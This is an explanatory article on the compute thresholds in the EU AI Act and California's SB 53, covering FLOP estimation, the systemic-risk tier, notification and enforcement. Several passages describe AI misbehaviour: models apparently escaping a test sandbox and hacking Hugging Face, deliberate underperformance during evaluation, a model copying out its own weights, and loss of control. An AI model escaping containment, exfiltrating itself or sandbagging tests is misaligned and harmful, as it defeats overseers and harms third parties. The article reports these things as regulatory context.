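# Training-compute tiers for AI models in the EU AI Act and California law

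## What does it mean to attach legal duties to a model by its training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used that number to decide which models need closer supervision. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A developer whose model crosses one of these thresholds takes on duties that developers of models trained with less compute do not have, including reporting serious incidents to a public authority.

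### Weights, copies, products and companies

A modern AI model is stored as a file of numbers, which developers call weights, or parameters when counting them. During training, software runs a huge amount of text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model.

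An operator runs a model by loading its weights into the memory of one or more chips. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can run the same weights at once. Companies build products around these copies, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, with their own instructions, filters and links to other software.

Suppose a firm trains one model, offers it to the public as a chatbot and licenses it to a bank, which builds a customer-service tool on it. This involves one set of weights, perhaps ten thousand copies, two products and two companies, and a law could attach duties to any of them. Much of the EU AI Act regulates how AI is used. It bans some practices and sets strict rules for AI in areas such as hiring and education, regardless of the underlying model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating companies instead, with rules for the large businesses that develop the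 most powerful models. American law already takes this approach in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

Under the compute rules, a model triggers the legal duties. California's law covers a company because of a model it has trained, and the law's heaviest duties apply only if the company also meets a revenue test.

The boundary between a model and a product is not fully settled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a long defence of such rules, Heim and Koessler (2024) count the weights and source code as the model and everything beyond them as the "system", but note that no common distinction exists. The boundary matters less for the threshold itself, because training compute is the computation used to produce the weights. Running more copies of the model does not add to it. The operations those copies use to serve customers are inference compute, which neither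 threshold counts.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. This unit is often confused with FLOPS, which chip makers use for speed in operations per second. The legal thresholds apply to the total number of operations, not the speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so about 53,000 of them would reach the EU threshold in that time.

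Nobody has to count the steps one by one. For the usual kind of language model, a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains where the six comes from. It shares its main title and one author with the earlier paper. Passing one token forwards through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, bringing the total to six. Three invented models illustrate the formula.

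| Invented model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | below | below |
| B | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | above | below |
| C | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | above | above |

Model A's training compute is about two-thirds of the EU threshold. Model B has nearly six times as many parameters and trains on the same amount of text, so its compute puts it well inside the EU's stricter tier but is barely a third of California's threshold.

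Model C exceeds the California threshold by 2 percent, which is within the formula's margin of error. Erben and colleagues tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, because it leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method whose result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. It is therefore easy to establish that one model used ten times as much compute as another, but it may not be easy to establish whether a model within a few percent of a threshold is above or below it.

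Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which changes the calculation. The network contains many sub-networks, and only a few of them process any given token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only these active parameters, since the idle ones do no arithmetic. The Commission's guidelines give the short formula for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. If model C were rebuilt as a mixture-of-experts model, with 50 billion of its trillion parameters active at a time, its estimate would drop to 5.1 × 10^24, below both thresholds, even though its weights file would be as big as before.

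Training also comes in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns from raw text. Later stages, such as fine-tuning, adapt it to particular kinds of work. Both laws count these later stages too. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought that including them made little practical difference, because fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to the total and, in the largest ordinary case they knew of, about 14 percent. A year later Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model in the later stages, and took this as a possible sign of a shift toward them.

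A developer can check the result with a second estimate based on hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved, typically between 20 and 60 percent. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a top speed near 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of top speed, a cluster of that size would pass the EU threshold after about 18 days and the California threshold after about six months. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap between them prompts questions.

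### Why lawmakers chose compute

If a legal duty applies before a model's release, developers need to be able to tell in advance whether the model is covered. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), an early proposal for rules of this kind, made this a condition of any workable definition. Developers can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists, or count its users until release. They can estimate its training compute earlier because they choose the number of parameters, gather the text and reserve the chips before training begins. With millions of dollars at stake, they also have good reason to estimate it accurately. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know whether a model will cross the compute threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins.

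Compute is also a single number that an outsider can in principle check without seeing how the model works. A cloud company that rents out chips, for example, knows how many a customer used and for how long. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observed that existing regimes rely on figures developers report themselves, and that no government had set up an independent technical means of verifying them.

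Training compute also reflects how much a developer spends. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They call their assumed rental price for chips rather optimistic, and the figures leave out staff and everything except the final large run. Anderljung and colleagues had earlier put 10^26 at nearly $100 million or more. On either estimate, a university group would not cross California's 10^26 threshold by accident. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a summary of a series of expert workshops, Toner and Fist found this good for competition, because a rule aimed at the most expensive models automatically exempts smaller developers. This protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite a trend in which the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

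A compute threshold is justified only if training compute is related to what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's "loss", a score for how badly it predicts the next token. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which the larger training runs reached lower loss. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, although particular abilities can appear suddenly, and a few get worse with scale before they get better. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people rely on them more heavily.

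Using compute as a proxy for risk relies on three links: from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. Heim and Koessler say that none of the three is tight, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Critics think it is too crude to be worth using. Its defenders answer that the alternatives are easier to game. A developer can deliberately keep a model's benchmark score low to avoid a law and lose little by it, whereas cutting training compute, with methods otherwise unchanged, means building a weaker model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, still found compute a "workable proxy" for the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at a given time, but argued that definitions should increasingly be based on capability.

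### Compute as a first filter

If compute is only a rough guide to risk, it should not determine much on its own, and the original case for thresholds accepted this. Heim and Koessler argue for using compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models for examination. What the developer must then do, if anything, depends on the results. Regulators in other fields work in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and study the risk in depth only if it does. EU law on online platforms requires risk assessments from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, whether or not each one is harmful.

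The practical argument for a compute threshold is that it limits how many models have to be tested. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack takes specialists, time and money. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that a regime with no filter would have to require such tests for every new model, which the largest companies could afford and many start-ups could not. Most of the work would also go into testing models that nobody had reason to suspect. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting all models below a figure such as 10^26 operations, so that small and academic developers could be certain the rules did not apply to them.

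Heim and Koessler would therefore require stronger evidence for heavier duties. In their view, training compute is a crude measure, but it can justify duties that are easy to meet and reverse, such as notifying a regulator or running tests. It can also justify some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, provided the developer may relax them once the model proves harmless. It cannot justify a final decision on which safeguards a model needs. They would keep compute out of most AI law, since discrimination by a hiring tool, for instance, depends on how an employer uses the tool, and copyright problems arise in models of every size.

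Testing in the second stage can reveal that a model above the compute threshold is harmless, and in the EU the developer can contest the classification. But the threshold does not trigger testing of a dangerous model below it, so someone has to notice that model by other means. The AI Act provides for such cases by letting the Commission place a model in the stricter tier whatever its training compute. How well the arrangement works depends a good deal on how often dangerous models fall below the threshold, and scaling laws alone are not enough to determine this.

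### How the thresholds became law

Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 operations as an example in July 2023, before the figure had any legal force. That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of adversarial testing. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Center for Data Innovation, which sees no strong technical basis for such definitions, said that no model on the market had yet crossed 10^26.

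Heim and Koessler read that as the purpose of the order, which was aimed at future models beyond the existing frontier. The EU set a lower threshold of 10^25, which already covered several models on sale when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, probably including OpenAI's GPT-4.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He asked whether a model's training compute and development cost were the right basis for a law, or whether it should look at a system's actual risks. President Trump rescinded the federal order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53 in September 2025, which includes a threshold of 10^26 operations in its definition of a frontier model. New York amended its own law in March 2026 to follow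 California's wording, and a bill in Illinois, SB 315, matches it. A new federal order in June 2026 provided for voluntary oversight of advanced models but not formal licensing.

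## Which models fall into the EU's systemic-risk tier?

The EU's stricter tier covers what the AI Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. Such a model falls into the tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates it individually. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the capability condition.

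### General-purpose models and the 10^23 line

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and is suitable for building into many kinds of product. The definition applies whether the developer sells access or gives the weights away, but it excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. Article 3(66) uses a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", for a finished product, such as a chatbot, that runs on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes.

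The definition contains no number that a developer could use for a quick check. The European Commission added one in its guidelines of July 2025, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The figure is based on one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its front, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. To convert that into operations, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of very roughly that size and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. One model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, while another with only 600 million, trained on about eleven times as much text, exceeded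 it.

The threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models is a rule of thumb, and the European Commission's guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather, while a model trained with fewer than 10^23 can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

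The Act places its duties on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the European Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models.

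### The presumption above 10^25

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The same article of the Act that creates the tier also supplies the shortcut: above 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities. (Article 3(67) defines the operation itself, as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers.)

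The definition depends on "the most advanced models", which change every few months, and the Commission expects the level of ability it requires to rise. The 10^25 figure, however, changes only if the Commission amends it.

Under Article 51, a model trained with less compute also belongs to the tier from the moment it has high-impact capabilities. For now, however, this capability test works in practice as a compute test. The Act leaves the Commission to specify the benchmarks and other tools for measuring capability, and until it does, the guidelines treat training compute as the only trigger for notification. In its published Q&A, the Commission states that it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 floating-point operations to notify it or follow the tier's safety duties unless it has designated their model.

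### Which operations count

For the EU's 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's weights. The 10^25 threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, a broader count in which the Commission wants providers, as a general rule, to include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
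|---|---|
| Pre-training | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Experiments whose only product is what the staff learned |
| Generating private synthetic data, discarded samples included | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
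| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during fine-tuning |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Developers often use it to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The rules can produce odd results when applied to distillation.

Model A from the earlier table has 70 billion parameters and takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Suppose its developer uses a larger model, with 400 billion parameters, to generate 5 trillion tokens of text, and keeps the best 2 trillion as part of model A's training data. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 operations. All of them count toward model A's total, including those used for the 3 trillion discarded tokens. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, which puts model A just inside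 the tier.

The smaller model's total excludes the operations used to train the larger model, perhaps several times 10^25, even though the smaller model learned from the larger one. If the developer published all 5 trillion tokens, the guidelines as written would also let it exclude the compute used to generate them, and the smaller model would fall back below the threshold. The Commission made this exception because synthetic text, once public, may be impossible to tell from other public text.

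Training after a model's release also adds to its compute total, because the Commission treats later versions as the same model if the same provider develops them from the same pre-training run. A model released at 8 × 10^24 operations could exceed the 10^25 threshold a year later through fine-tuning alone.

### Estimating the total

Providers may choose how to estimate training compute. The guidelines describe both the short formula and the hardware estimate, and illustrate the second with an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's A100. At a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, the total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 operations. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. Every operation counts as one, whatever its numerical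 precision, so a developer can't lower the total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic, which chips perform faster.

With the permitted margin of 30 percent, the true value behind an estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. Near the threshold, whether a provider must notify depends on its own estimate. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty, and can check that documentation afterwards.

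### Two weeks to notify

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. A package of amendments to the Act in July 2026 did not change this article.

The second part of that deadline matters more, because developers plan large training runs in advance. The Commission expects a provider to estimate cumulative compute before the main pre-training run starts, and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. A cluster like Meta's takes about 18 days to reach the threshold, so a developer that knows on the first day that its run will exceed the threshold has to send its notice before the model crosses it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use for the rest of the model's life.

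The notification can be brief. Under the guidelines, it should include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations.

A provider gains little by not telling the Commission about a model that meets the condition for the tier. Once the Commission learns of the model, it can designate it and fine the provider. The tier's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if the designation comes later.

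### Contesting the presumption

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model does not belong in the tier. Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", and the provider bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model can't match the most advanced models despite its training compute.

To rebut the presumption, the Commission wants a provider to submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training, for example from scaling laws. It also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, kinds of input and output, tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model is above the threshold, which helps a provider at 1.2 × 10^25 more than one at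 10^26. It compares the model with the best models at the time of notification, so a provider whose model is just above the threshold should have a better case each year, provided the best models keep improving and the threshold stays the same.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its outputs, though the provider can count them towards its duties inside the tier. This seems right, because if safeguards removed a model from the tier, the tier's rules would no longer require its provider to keep them working.

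The provider must comply with the duties while the Commission considers its arguments, and it has the right to see a draft of any rejection and respond to it. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds. The Commission has also said that it may consider evidence that arrives after the notification and may set conditions for reexamining the case.

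### Designation and the criteria of Annex XIII

The Commission may also place a general-purpose model in the tier, regardless of its training compute, if it finds that the model matches the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act.

The Commission has to take seven criteria into account, which Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists under the letters (a) to (g):

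- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, measured for instance in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text to text or text to image, with the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each, and special types of data such as biological sequences;
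- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union;
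- (g) the number of registered end users.

Points (a) to (c) concern the resources used to build the model, and they overlap heavily because the first two largely determine the third. Points (d) and (e) concern what the model can do. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation, which makes point (e) relevant to AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software.

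Points (f) and (g) concern how widely a model is used. They fit the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale through the companies building on a model, and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Training compute does not measure reach. A model trained with 10^26 operations can have few customers, while thousands of businesses may use one trained with less compute.

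Suppose a provider offers the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, without the synthetic data, to 12,000 registered companies in the EU. The model's training compute of 6.3 × 10^24 operations is below the threshold, so the provider does not have to notify the Commission. Under point (f), however, the Act presumes that the model has a high impact on the internal market. This presumption has less effect than the one in Article 51, because it covers only one of seven criteria and creates no obligations for the provider unless the Commission designates the model.

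It is less clear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which suggests that a very widely used model of middling ability could qualify. But the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. If a model were designated mainly for its number of customers, its provider would have a serious argument against the designation in court.

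The reach criteria also measure use only roughly. They count registered users, so a bank that runs one copy of a model counts the same as a bank that runs a thousand. End users are also counted by registration, though the Act sets no figure for them, and someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain, may never register with the provider. None of the seven criteria mentions the number of copies in operation or the inference compute they consume, although "scalability" in point (e) could perhaps cover how easily a model runs in large numbers. Lawmakers had considered use when they wrote about the thresholds, since Recital 111 allows them to reflect how many users a model may affect, but the threshold adopted in Article 51 reflects only training.

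A provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it that its model has been designated. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider may ask again after another six months. Article 52 gives the right to request reassessment only to providers of models designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model entered the tier through the compute presumption has to rely on the arguments it may submit with its notification, and on the Commission's statement that it is willing to consider later evidence.

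### The published list

Article 52 also requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. In late October 2026, the Commission's page on the article did not name any models or link to a list.

The Commission knows more than that page shows. According to its published account of enforcement, the AI Office, which supervises these models, had been receiving information from providers of the most advanced models since August 2025. In September 2026 the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, an article on a German AI site that cites the technology publication heise.

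Outsiders therefore have to infer which models are in the tier. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Irish AI accountability lab AIAL, treats two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, as systemic-risk models because of their size, their technical advances and their place among the leading models. This inference is reasonable for frontier models, but it is much harder to make for a model near 10^25 operations whose developer doesn't publish its training compute, or for one whose provider has successfully contested the presumption.

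## What must the provider of a systemic-risk model do in the EU, and who checks?

The provider of a systemic-risk model has the same duties as every other general-purpose model provider, plus four more. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. The provider does most of the checking itself, and no authority has to approve a model before release. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test models, require a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines.

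### What every provider must do

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and hand it over if the AI Office asks. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the model's architecture, its training data and methods, the compute used and the energy consumed. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also describe its evaluations and adversarial testing.

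The provider must write separate documents explaining the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. It also needs a copyright policy, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.

The only document that Article 53 makes public is a summary of the training content, which follows a template from the AI Office. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the provider must publish the summary on its website, and wherever else it publicly distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. Compliance has been patchy. AIAL, the Irish accountability lab, assessed 39 summaries in 2026 and listed another 20 as missing.

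Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, don't have to write either set of documents unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Article 55 states the four added duties briefly, using terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art". It doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how many days a provider has to report an incident. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code's transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53. Its third chapter, on safety and security, covers Article 55 and is meant only for providers of systemic-risk models.

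The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard replaces it. Those that don't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same duties. The Commission could still find a signatory in breach, because following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would.

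The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, had roughly two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. It included no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission said that most relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it.

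Meta still has all its duties under the Act even though it refused to sign. But because it didn't sign, the AI Office knows less about how it complies, and according to the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Evaluation and adversarial testing

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. As part of this, they must conduct and document adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful.

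Under the Code, the provider chooses testing methods to suit the risk. It might give the model a set of expert questions, have it carry out tasks in a simulated computer network, or compare how well people complete a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The testers must make a serious attempt to bring out everything the model can do, since a poor score might otherwise only reflect poor testing. They must also consider that the model may be deliberately underperforming.

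The Code also calls for independent external evaluators. A provider can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The provider makes the first judgement on whether either exception applies, which gives it a good deal of discretion.

### Assessing and mitigating systemic risks

The broadest of the four duties is to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from a model's development, release or use. A later section discusses how far this covers models that a company uses only internally. Signatories to the Code carry out this duty mainly through two documents, a framework for the company and a report for each model.

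The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. It defines levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and the safeguards each level requires. It must also explain which risks the company considers acceptable and who in the company is responsible for them.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, for example a model that makes it much easier for a malicious person to build such a weapon.
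- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each one, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold back the release. Safeguards might include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or opening access in stages.

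In the Safety and Security Model Report, the provider applies this process to a particular model. The provider describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, explains why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable, and includes any reports from external evaluators.

Suppose the developer of model B, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier table, notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 June. If it has no framework yet, it must finish one within four weeks, by 29 March, and give the AI Office a copy within five business days after that. The model report is due by the release date. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim report instead and deliver the full version up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may receive the full analysis only after the model's release.

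The provider continues to assess the model after release. It has to update the report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training, new tools, more inference compute or a serious incident can each give it such a reason. For its most capable models, the provider must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

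The Code sets out detailed procedures but lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore get similar test results from equally capable models and make different decisions about release. The AI Office can challenge such a decision, but it would need enough technical evidence to show that the company's reasoning is wrong.

### Reporting serious incidents

Providers must track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code sets deadlines for these reports, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

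| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The initial report can be brief. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days after that.

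*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment in July 2026. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, OpenAI had five days to report it.

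Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint doesn't show that OpenAI missed a deadline, since incident reports are confidential and a member of parliament might not see one.

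### Protecting the weights and the machines

The fourth duty is to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Much of this work consists of controlling who can access the model's weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring.

A provider that has signed the Code first sets a security goal naming the attackers it intends to keep out, who must include outside criminals and its own staff. It then chooses measures to meet that goal. For model weights it hasn't released, these include keeping a register of every device and location that stores them, encrypting the files, and limiting how many people have access. The provider documents the goal and the measures for the AI Office.

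A provider need not follow this part of the Code for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because stealing the weaker model would gain an attacker little. As open-weight models improve, more models qualify for this exemption, but the duty in Article 55 still applies to them.

### How the Commission enforces the duties

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under the Act, and national authorities support it. Providers had a year to adjust before the Commission could use its powers.

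- Models that went on the EU market from 2 August 2025 had to comply from that date, but the Commission could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026.
- For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the rules apply from 2 August 2027, according to an FAQ from the European Commission (2025).

The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and plans to use its formal powers where these aren't enough.

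The mildest of these is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation a provider must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, either because the provider's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access through an API (which lets software send requests to the model) or other means, including source code. The law firm CMS noted that a draft of the detailed rules would also have let the Commission demand the weights and access to the hosting infrastructure. The final rules entered into force on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes the Act's documents,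 the rules cover technical access, the selection of experts, and the procedure for imposing fines.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Article 53, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply with the request. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

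Article 93 explicitly lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, not with Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. To demand mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". If a provider has simply neglected its risk assessment, a fine is the more direct response.

Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million, while a start-up with €50 million could in theory pay €15 million, or 30 percent of its turnover. The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. It must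 also keep the fine proportionate and take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In his account, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, written their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

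The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. Article 91 has no exception for simple requests, which a company may ignore in some other areas of EU law, although any answer it gives must be accurate.

TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish article about a Commission briefing on 1 September, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. It describes one set of requests about the safety and security of the most advanced models and another about copyright and transparency. The second set focused on providers that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a training-data summary. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, also reports more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to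 1 September, possibly mistaking the date of the briefing for the date they were sent.

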